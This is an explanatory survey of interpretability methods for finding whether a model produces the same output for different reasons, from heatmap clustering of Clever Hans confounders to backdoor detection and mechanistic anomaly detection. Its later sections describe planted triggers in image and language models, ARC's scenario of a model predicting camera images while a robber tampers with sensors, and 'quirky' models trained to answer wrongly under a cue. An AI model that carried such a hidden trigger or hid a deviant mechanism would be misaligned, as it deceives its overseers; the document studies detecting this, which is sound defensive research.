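Looking through thousands of heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps for one class so that a person only has to inspect the clusters.

After computing the heatmaps with LRP, SpRAy shrinks them to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a grid of 20 × 20 cells over each heatmap and added up the relevance in each cell, which gave 400 numbers per picture. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells produced much the same results.

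SpRAy then builds a *similarity graph*, a network of links between similar heatmaps. It links each heatmap to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. In a table *W*, it enters 1 for each linked pair and 0 for every other pair. A second table, *D*, has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The difference between them is the *graph Laplacian*:

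$$L=D-W$$

The Laplacian is useful because it shows how easily the graph falls apart. Suppose we give each heatmap *i* a number *v<sub>i</sub>*. Then

$$v^{\top}Lv=\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the graph has two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number and the sum is still zero. An *eigenvector* of *L* is a list of numbers that *L* only scales, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected groups.

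For example, four heatmaps that form two linked pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually have a few links between them. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The second eigenvalue is still far below the third. This jump is the *eigengap*, and the number of eigenvalues before it is an estimate of the number of clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled Laplacian so they could compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

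Heatmaps in the same group have similar values in the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so a simple clustering algorithm can use those values to separate the groups. A person then looks at the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster and decides what they have in common. To help with this, Lapuschkin and colleagues drew a map with t-SNE, which has the same purpose as UMAP.

They illustrated the eigengap with random numbers from four groups centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero. With 0.4, the groups overlapped a little but the gap was still clear, and with 0.8 there was no distinct gap. A missing eigengap therefore does not show that a model has only one reason for a class, because the heatmaps for different reasons may overlap.

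### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark for comparing image classifiers that contains 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. They examined a *Fisher vector* classifier, an older type of model that summarises the edges and textures in several parts of a picture and then weighs the summaries. They also examined a deep neural network that had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection.

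The two models were about equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 80% for the Fisher vector classifier and 82% for the network. But their heatmaps were very different. The network's relevance was mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was often concentrated on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs.

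The tag is a *confounder*, a feature that is correlated with the label in the data but isn't a valid reason for it. Correct predictions based on a confounder are called *Clever Hans behaviour*, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses:

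- pictures in which the relevance lay on a horse and rider
- pictures in which it lay on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- upright (portrait) pictures in which it lay on the tag
- wide (landscape) pictures in which it lay on the tag

The network's heatmaps and the photographs each formed only one main cluster. So clustering the photographs would not have revealed the tag, which covers only a few pixels.

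Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they do not depend on LRP or the clustering.

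Lapuschkin and colleagues count the two tag clusters as separate strategies, but the classifier relies on the same tag in both. The heatmaps probably ended up in different clusters because SpRAy resizes them all to the same square, which squeezes portrait and landscape pictures in different directions and puts the tag's relevance in different cells of the grid. If a reason is what the classifier detected rather than where it was, the classifier had three reasons for predicting "horse", and SpRAy split one of them by position.

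The hurdles show why it helps to look at heatmaps as well as accuracy. Both models found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The network relied on the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network was good at recognising horses in that pose.

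Clustering is less necessary when a classifier uses the same poor reason for a whole class. The Fisher vector classifier detected boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and the boats themselves often counted against the prediction. The average heatmap for the class showed this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the classifier a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

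### The aeroplane classifier

The neural network had a flaw of its own, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye for all 20 classes. They noticed it when they used SpRAy and saw unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane". In one small cluster, much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture, away from the aeroplane.

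The researchers had added the edges because the network accepts only square pictures. They filled the empty space above and below wide photographs by repeating the outermost pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced a plain blue band. The network had learned to treat plain bands as evidence for an aeroplane.

Clustering the photographs also separated many of the aeroplanes in a blue sky from those on the ground, but this only showed that the pictures looked different. The heatmaps showed which part of the image the network was using in the blue-sky pictures.

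Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the explanation by making the pictures square in other ways:

- Mirroring the edge of the picture, cropping it, or filling the space with a random colour all lowered the average score for "aeroplane" on pictures of aeroplanes.
- Random noise lowered it most, as one would expect if the network was looking for an area without structure.
- Sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did.

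They also tried this on pictures without aeroplanes, where plain bands of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score. Bands at the top and bottom (about 3,800 pictures) had a larger effect on average than bands at the sides (about 900 pictures). This fits the heatmaps, which showed little relevance at the sides.

The bands were only a supporting reason, because most of the network's relevance across all aeroplane pictures lay on the aeroplanes. A cluster can therefore show that some pictures share an extra piece of evidence without showing that their predictions depend on it.

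### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can look at the eigenvalues for each of 20 classes, but ImageNet's standard set has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore added a score that ranks the classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate into clusters. The score is high when the cluster centres are far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. They averaged the score over several clusterings because the right number of clusters is unknown.

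They first tried it on handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured 20% of the pictures of that digit, left all the others white, and trained a network on the result. They then tested the network on pictures that were all coloured to see whether it had learned to rely on the colour.

The separation score was high for six of the ten networks. In five of these, accuracy fell from 98–99% on normal pictures to below 30% on the coloured ones, so the networks had learned the colour. The method missed the network trained with coloured 8s, which often mistook other coloured digits for an 8 but had a score close to zero.

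On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class contained a confounder. In the other two sets, the score predicted confounders hardly better than chance. Even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained confounders, so a low score does not rule one out. The check also depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counted as a confounder.

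The highest-ranked class was "laptop", which had a large cluster of almost identical product pictures. Other clusters included pictures of garbage trucks with the same watermark, and of stoles (a kind of shawl) on mannequins whose heads had high relevance. In the class "carton", many pictures had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and some had a second one in Latin letters in the corner.

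Some of these confounders had little effect on the predictions. Anders and colleagues trained a copy of the network further on 100 of the classes, then inserted each confounder into all the test pictures. Adding a pattern of jigsaw pieces made accuracy collapse, since many pictures in the class "jigsaw puzzle" had no other sign of a puzzle. Adding the garbage truck watermark barely changed accuracy, even though the watermark had high relevance in the heatmaps and formed a clearly separate cluster. The separation of a cluster is therefore a poor guide to how much its evidence affects predictions.

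Anders and colleagues also clustered the relevances of neurons inside the network. Simple confounders, such as a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, stood out most clearly at the pixel level. For the class "swimming trunks", the clusters were clearest at an intermediate layer. The two most distinct clusters were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the third showed men's bare chests, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not a valid sign of them. Clustering pixel relevances is a poor way to find bare chests because they can appear anywhere in a picture and at any size.

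### From pixels to concepts

A *convolutional* network, a common type of image network, applies each of its small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. The outputs of one detector form a *channel*. One channel might respond to fur, another to round buttons and a third to thin white lines. Researchers call each of these patterns a *concept*.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to explain what a network recognised as well as where. Its method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), runs LRP back to a chosen layer and adds up each channel's relevance over all positions, so a copyright tag counts towards the same total whether it is in the left or right corner.

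To find where in the picture a concept was, CRP continues backwards with only the chosen channels, *θ*, and sets the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero:

$$R_i(\theta)=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,\mathbf 1[j\in\theta]\,R_j$$

In the two-input example, keeping only *h*₁ gives relevances of 2 and 2, and keeping only *h*₂ gives 3 and −1. An ordinary heatmap would show a weak positive relevance of 1 for *x*₂. CRP shows that *x*₂ supported the output through *h*₁ and opposed it through *h*₂.

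What a channel detects can't be read from the numbers, so CRP shows the pictures in which the channel had the highest relevance, cropped to the relevant area, and a person names the concept. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. CRP showed that channels for a red spot and black eyes were relevant there, but that the most relevant concept was the dotted pattern on the bird's body.

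The same concept can be a good reason for predicting one class and a bad reason for predicting another. Achtibat and colleagues examined a picture of a safe with a watermark and found a channel that responded to thin white strokes. They then searched for other classes in which this channel was relevant. It helped the network recognise whistles, mops, screws and can openers by similar watermarks, but it also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Removing the channel would have removed a confounder from some classes and valid evidence from others. Switching off the channels that responded to the watermark made the network less confident, but it still recognised the safe.

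Achtibat and colleagues measured relevance because a channel can be active without supporting the prediction. In one network, four channels responded to buttons on both remote controls and laptop keyboards. For a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for rectangular keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, these signs were almost reversed. The activations alone would have suggested that the channels had much the same role.

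All these methods need a person to interpret the result, and Achtibat and colleagues tested how well people do this. They trained one image classifier to rely on a thick black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Participants saw an explanation of a prediction and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
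|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% |

Participants who saw heatmaps from Integrated Gradients did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet they were the most confident in their answers. The participants also knew which confounder to look for, so people who inspect clusters for unknown confounders may do worse.

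### Prototypes

CRP explains one picture at a time. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, extended it to find the pathways of a whole class. For every training picture in the class, their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), makes a list *ν* of the relevance of each channel. It then describes all the lists for class *k* with a *Gaussian mixture*:

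$$p^k(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,\mathcal N(\nu;\,\mu_i^k,\Sigma_i^k)$$

Each term describes a cloud of pictures, where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the cloud's centre, *Σ<sub>i</sub>* describes its width and direction, and *λ<sub>i</sub>* is its share of the class. Each centre is a *prototype*, a typical combination of concepts, and PCX illustrates it with the closest training picture. The user chooses the number of prototypes.

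For a new picture, PCX calculates which cloud it most likely belongs to and how unusual it is for the class. The difference between the picture's list and the prototype, *ν* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*, shows which concepts the network relied on more or less than usual. For one flamingo picture, the network relied more on water and less on red than in a typical flamingo prediction. The picture was closest to a prototype for flamingos standing in water.

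In the class "carton", the most characteristic concept was the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found. Dreyer and colleagues also found a cluster of cartons with cats inside, where the network used features of the cat as evidence for a carton. These pictures counted as outliers until Dreyer and colleagues raised the number of prototypes, which gave the cats a separate prototype. The number of pathways found with PCX therefore depends on how many prototypes the user chooses.

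Other prototypes came from errors in the data. Some pictures labeled "tiger cat" showed tigers, and some labeled "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages, showed buses. Many pictures of Windsor ties had such low resolution that the model had learned to use blur as a reason to predict a Windsor tie.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance works better than activation for this purpose. They took eight similar animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, calculated one prototype for each and assigned new pictures to the nearest prototype. PCX picked the right class for 56% to 71% of the pictures with LRP relevances, depending on the network, and for 28% to 40% with the highest activation in each channel. Relevances therefore separated the classes better, but the experiment did not test whether they correctly separate different reasons within one class. Using more prototypes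 made the results less stable when the researchers left out part of the data.

Adding up relevance over each channel should solve the problem of the two tag clusters, because the tag's position no longer affects the list. Other differences in how a photograph was taken can still affect it. A close-up of a flamingo shows feathers and a distant view shows water, so the two pictures activate different channels. Dreyer and colleagues note that flamingos photographed from different distances or angles can have separate prototypes. The person who inspects the prototypes must again decide whether they show different reasons or different views of the same bird.

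### Brain scans

Medical researchers have used the same tools to check models that diagnose disease. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in magnetic resonance images of the head. Before training a network, researchers usually run a program that removes the skull and everything else outside the brain from the images. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that this *skull-stripping* gives the network an unintended clue.

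They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They prepared the scans with and without the skull, and also converted them to pure black and white at three different brightness thresholds, which removes the contrast between the brain's grey and white matter and leaves only shapes. For each version, they trained the network up to 30 times with different divisions of the data and different starting weights.

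| Version of the scans | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. After that, removing the greys made little difference, so the network hardly needed the texture of the brain tissue. The LRP heatmaps support this, with most of the relevance along the outer edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the sharp outline that skull-stripping creates.

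The brain's outline is a less obvious confounder than a copyright tag, because Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain and doctors use brain volume as a sign of it. But the outline also depends on the program that draws it. Tinauer and colleagues tested the networks on 759 scans from Austrian studies. Accuracy on skull-stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while accuracy on scans with the skull stayed about the same, at 72.3%. Skull-stripping therefore gave almost no advantage on the Austrian scans. It had shifted the measured brain volumes in these scans relative to the original ones, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

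This main result came from comparing versions of the scans and averaging the heatmaps, not from clustering. The outline mattered for most of the scans, much as the water did for most of the boat pictures, so it did not set one group of scans apart from the rest.

Clustering did separate some of the network's mistakes. When Tinauer and colleagues applied SpRAy to healthy people whom the network had wrongly classified as patients, the heatmaps from skull-stripped scans formed two groups. One group showed more relevance in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and the other showed more around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle. The network therefore seems to have made the same wrong diagnosis for two different reasons. The heatmaps are the only evidence for this, because Tinauer and colleagues did not edit the scans to confirm it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had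 done with the horse pictures.

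## Can internal activity reveal a different reason behind the same output?

SHAP values and heatmaps divide a prediction among parts of the input, so they can miss a change in the computation. For example, SHAP values cannot show when the earlier network switches between its two formulas for A-or-B. The network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce while processing a sample, would probably show the switch.

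Activations differ between almost any two samples, including two ordinary photographs of the same road sign, so a detector has to pick out the differences that reflect another mechanism. Researchers test this ability on networks in which someone has planted a second reason for an output.

### Planted triggers

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen output whenever the input contains a *trigger*. For example, an attacker might add training pictures of stickered stop signs labeled as speed limit signs. The trained network still classifies ordinary signs correctly, so its accuracy on normal test pictures does not reveal the rule.

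In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reasoned that a network gives the two kinds of sign the same label for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed limit sign in the real one, and the features of a stop sign together with the sticker in the altered picture. They expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer, just before the output.

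Their method, *activation clustering*, has four steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample.
2. Separate the samples by class.
3. Reduce each sample's activations to ten numbers with *independent component analysis*, which looks for statistically independent signals in the data.
4. Divide each class into two groups with *two-means*, which works like k-medoids with two groups but uses averages as the centres.

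Two-means always produces two groups, whether or not the class contains a trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed three ways to check the result. The simplest is to compare the sizes of the groups, since an attacker can usually alter only a small share of the data. Another is the silhouette score, which should be higher when there really are two groups. The third is to train a new network without one of the groups and use it to classify that group. If the new network classifies most of a group labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, the group probably contains the trigger.

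Activation clustering was tested on handwritten digits with a small pattern in the corner, traffic signs with a sticker, and film reviews with an unusual signature at the end. When 10% of each digit class carried the pattern, the method put 99.97% of the samples in the right group. Clustering the raw images got 58.6% right, below the 90% an analyst would get by calling every sample genuine. On the signs and reviews, activation clustering made no errors.

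### Ordinary classes can split too

If a class is varied, the method might split it into its natural subgroups instead of separating genuine from altered samples. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated genuine from altered samples with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the network had learned to distinguish the merged class from the other digits, but that training never required it to distinguish a 7 from an 8.

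This helps with finding triggers but makes natural pathways harder to find. A network may recognise 7s and 8s by different strokes but produce similar activations for both by the last layer. A class whose activations do not split in the last layer may still have several mechanisms in earlier layers.

Chen and colleagues also ran the method on classes without a trigger.

| Class | Smaller group, with trigger | Smaller group, without | Silhouette, with trigger | Silhouette, without |
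|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

No silhouette threshold works for all of these classes, because the clean 1s scored higher than the 2s with a trigger, and the warning signs scored the same with or without one. A rule that flags any group smaller than a third of its class would wrongly flag the clean 4s. The retraining check was much more reliable. It divides the number of samples in a group that the new network assigns to their original label by the number it assigns to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for groups with the trigger and at least 3.5 for genuine groups.

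Later work found more problems with activation clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the activations of clean and altered samples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet networks that nobody had tampered with. Many sets of clean images had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets that also included images altered to mislead the network. A clear split is therefore not evidence of tampering, though it can still be a reason to inspect the two groups.

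### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Activation clustering starts without knowing which samples are normal. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a problem called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which instead assumes a set of samples on which people trust the model to work in the normal way. The task is to decide whether the model produced a new output by the same mechanism.

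ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber plans to replace it with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Someone who sees only the prediction cannot tell the two cases apart.

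In mathematical terms, let *f(x)* be the model's output for a new sample and *E[f]* the average output on the trusted samples. The question is how much of

$$f(x)-E[f]$$

the normal mechanisms explain. SHAP values divide the same kind of difference among input features. Here the aim is to divide it among mechanisms.

Looking for an unusual reason behind an output is different from looking for an unusual input, because a model may process a strange photograph in the normal way or an ordinary-looking one in an abnormal way.

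The trusted samples may involve several mechanisms, including a few bad ones that nobody noticed. ARC proposes choosing a small number *ε* that is larger than the likely share of bad mechanisms. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the normal behaviour could then be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new output if any of these sets fails to explain it.

Suppose three mechanisms account for 90%, 9% and 1% of the trusted outputs, and *ε* is 2%. The first two together account for 99%, so they could be the complete set of good mechanisms, and the detector would flag any output from the third. It would not flag an output from the second, because the other two account for only 91%. The detector flags outputs from any mechanism this rare, even if the mechanism is harmless.

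New mechanisms make this problem more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted samples, the detector might flag a clever defence against a robber just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. ARC tentatively suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both sensors in the same way, by keeping the diamond in place, while a robber has to deceive each one separately. ARC had neither a working algorithm for this idea nor a precise definition of what it means to explain a model's behaviour.

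It suggested backdoors as a first test because researchers know which mechanism produced each output. It also listed more natural cases. For example, as in the A-or-B example, a language model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true.

### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions to give them two known ways of answering. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob".

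In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true result, so Bob accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. Bob and the other character both reject 12 + 14 = 50, so the model gives the same answer under two different rules.

Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to easy questions with Alice's name, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob from Alice on hard questions. This imitates a situation in which people can check only the easy answers. For each layer of the model, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether an answer is true. They then measured how far a new sample's probe outputs, *x*, were from those of the trusted samples, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

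$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the average for the trusted samples, and *Σ* describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the trusted samples have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. A new sample 5 units from the average has a distance of 5 if it differs in the first direction, but only 0.5 if it differs in the second, where such a difference is common.

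The detector reached an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous sample gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that every trusted prompt in this design contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed merely by noticing that the name was missing. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 16 names for each character. The trusted samples used four of Alice's names, and the test samples used twelve other names for each character. With one exception, a standard detector on Mistral did no better with the extra names than with the original two, and it often did much worse.

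Johnston and colleagues compared many detectors. Some measured the Mahalanobis distance between activations. Others used the *local outlier factor*, which is high when a sample lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. A third type estimated how much replacing the activations of each attention head would change the answer. Attention heads are components that move information between words. Detectors fitted only to trusted samples reached a best average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When detectors could also learn from the unlabelled test samples, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79.

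The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the best results for detectors fitted only to trusted samples:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Some of the scores are low because Llama did not learn to answer the hemisphere and science questions differently for the two characters, which left little to detect. It did learn separate rules for populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor. The population task was also unusually hard because Alice's trusted answers were all "true" and her test answers were all "false".

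Even the high scores are somewhat inflated, because Johnston and colleagues picked the best detector for each task after seeing the results. Someone looking for an unknown mechanism would have to choose a detector in advance, and no detector worked well on every task and model.

The most useful samples for this question are those on which both rules give the same answer. On Mistral, the local outlier factor of the activations had an average AUROC of 0.84 on these samples and 0.81 on the rest. On Llama, it was 0.76 and 0.77. The detector did about as well on both groups, so it was not relying on Bob's wrong answers.

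But the experiment does not show whether the detector responded to a different calculation or only to the model's representation of who was speaking. To answer as Bob, the model first has to recognise one of Bob's names, and its activations may record this even when the rules give the same answer.

Using many detectors did not help much either. The performance of several activation-based detectors was correlated at 0.97 or more across tasks and layers, so they probably picked up the same differences. Detectors based on changes to the attention heads were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types brought no improvement.

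### Functional attribution

Another way to compare mechanisms is to look at which of the network's weights two outputs depend on. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang adapted to trace predictions back to training examples, measure this shared dependence. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) used them to test whether trusted samples can account for a new output.

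The method needs the trained network and a set of trusted samples, but not the original training data:

1. Record the network's own prediction for every trusted and new sample. The method uses these predictions in place of correct labels.
2. Change all the weights slightly and at random, while keeping them close to their trained values and keeping errors on a separate set of trusted samples low.
3. Calculate each sample's *loss*, which measures how far the altered network has moved away from the original prediction.
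4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, so that each sample has a long list of losses.
5. Calculate how closely the new sample's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted samples. A weak relationship suggests a different mechanism.

Let *ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x)* be the loss of sample *x* after the *t*th change. The *covariance* between a trusted sample *z* and a new sample *x* over *T* changes is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z,x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell_t(z)-\bar\ell(z)\bigr]\bigl[\ell_t(x)-\bar\ell(x)\bigr]$$

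where the bar denotes a sample's average loss. The covariance is positive if the same changes to the weights tend to harm both predictions. Anomalous samples often have losses that vary a lot, which can distort the covariance, so Keenan and colleagues usually rescale it to a correlation between −1 and 1. They then average the correlations with all the trusted samples. For images, they average within each class and take the highest result, because a normal picture should resemble the trusted pictures of at least one class.

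The network that computes A-or-B by addition shows what the correlation measures. Its score is

$$s=w_A A+w_B B-t$$

where *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* are the weights of the two features and *t* is the threshold. The score for (1,0) depends on *w<sub>A</sub>* and *t*, and the score for (0,1) depends on *w<sub>B</sub>* and *t*. If we change all three numbers independently by similar small amounts, two samples of the type (1,0) have a correlation of 1, while (1,0) and (0,1) have a correlation of 0.5 because they share only the threshold.

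If all the trusted samples were of the type (1,0), the method could therefore recognise (0,1) as different, even though both samples go through the same addition, which counted earlier as a single mechanism. Functional attribution measures how much two outputs depend on the same weights, but it does not determine how much they must share to count as products of the same mechanism.

### Flat directions

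Keenan and colleagues also explain why an unusual mechanism should produce a weak correlation. For small changes, the covariance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z,x)\approx\nabla\ell(z)^\top\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x)$$

The *gradient* ∇*ℓ(x)* lists how strongly each weight affects the loss on *x*. The matrix *H* describes how quickly the total loss on the trusted samples rises as the weights move in different directions. *β* and *γ* control how strongly the method keeps that loss low and the weights near their trained values, and *I* is the identity matrix.

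A small change to the weights damages normal predictions if it is in a *sharp* direction, but hardly affects them if it is in a *flat* one. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact should therefore depend mostly on flat directions, while normal predictions depend mostly on sharp ones. If the two had no directions in common, the covariance would be zero.

The method can separate mechanisms even when they overlap, as real ones do. Suppose *βH* + *γI* is 100 in a sharp direction and 1 in a flat one. The random changes are then about ten times as large in the flat direction. Two normal samples that depend only on the sharp direction have a correlation of 1. An anomalous sample that depends equally on both directions has a correlation of only about 0.1 with either normal sample, because its loss varies mainly with the flat direction.

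Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate *H* in full. They ranked the directions from sharpest to flattest and added up the squared gradients in that order. The first 208 directions contained 90% of the total for normal samples, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% for samples with a trigger. The formula assumes the loss has a simpler shape than it does in real networks, so it explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

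### How well does it work?

The main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with known backdoors. Keenan and colleagues examined 25 combinations of seven types of backdoor and four datasets, in which 5% of the training data carried the trigger. They measured success with the *defence effectiveness rating* (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\frac{1+\text{fall in the trigger's success rate}-\text{fall in normal accuracy}}{2}$$

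A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If a defence reduces the trigger's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points, it scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.96.

The best version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, STRIP. STRIP blends each image with others and checks how much the predictions vary. The simplest version of functional attribution, which averages over all trusted samples, scored 0.89. When all the new samples were available at once, functional attribution could also compare them with one another, and its average rose to 0.97.

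For functional attribution and STRIP, Keenan and colleagues calculated these figures using whichever cutoff gave the highest rating, but someone using either method in practice would have to set the cutoff without knowing which samples carry the trigger. Rare triggers were also much harder to detect. When only 0.1% of the training data carried the trigger, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best competing method 0.59.

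Functional attribution always had an AUROC above 0.98 on language models with planted triggers. The table compares it with the best of four activation-based detectors on fully trained models.

| Test | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Trigger inferred from a user's biography, Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.76 |

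The advantage was largest when the model had to infer the trigger from context. Activation-based detectors can also be misled deliberately, so a method that does not use activations is a useful second check.

These language-model tests provide little evidence about identical outputs, though, because the triggered model always replied with the same hostile phrase, which a text search could have found. The image tests are more relevant because pictures with the trigger get the same label as genuine members of a class. In one network, a map based on the correlations clearly separated the two groups.

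Keenan and colleagues tested identical outputs most directly with the quirky addition model. Using only Alice's samples as the trusted set, they detected Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0, even though both characters answer only "True" or "False". On a map of the correlations, the samples grouped first by answer, and then each answer's samples split into separate groups for Alice and Bob.

We would expect this pattern from two mechanisms, but the test was easy. Several activation-based detectors were also perfect or nearly perfect on addition. The questions were no harder than those in training, and there were only two names, so the method could have detected the name instead of the rule. Nobody has yet reported results for functional attribution on the tasks where Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed.

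### What remains preliminary

Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on cases other than backdoors preliminary. Their method detected images altered to fool one classifier with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the type of alteration. On pictures from outside the training data, it was competitive with specialised detectors but did not always beat them. In a language model with two triggers, the correlations separated the two triggered behaviours from each other and from normal replies. This suggests the method could find several unknown mechanisms at once, although both behaviours also had distinctive wording.

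Computing time is another obstacle. On one high-end graphics processor, the method took about 26 seconds per sample for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 seconds for the smaller Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using functional attribution only on the samples it flags as suspicious. Using fewer weight changes would also help. In one image test, 250 changes worked almost as well as the full number.

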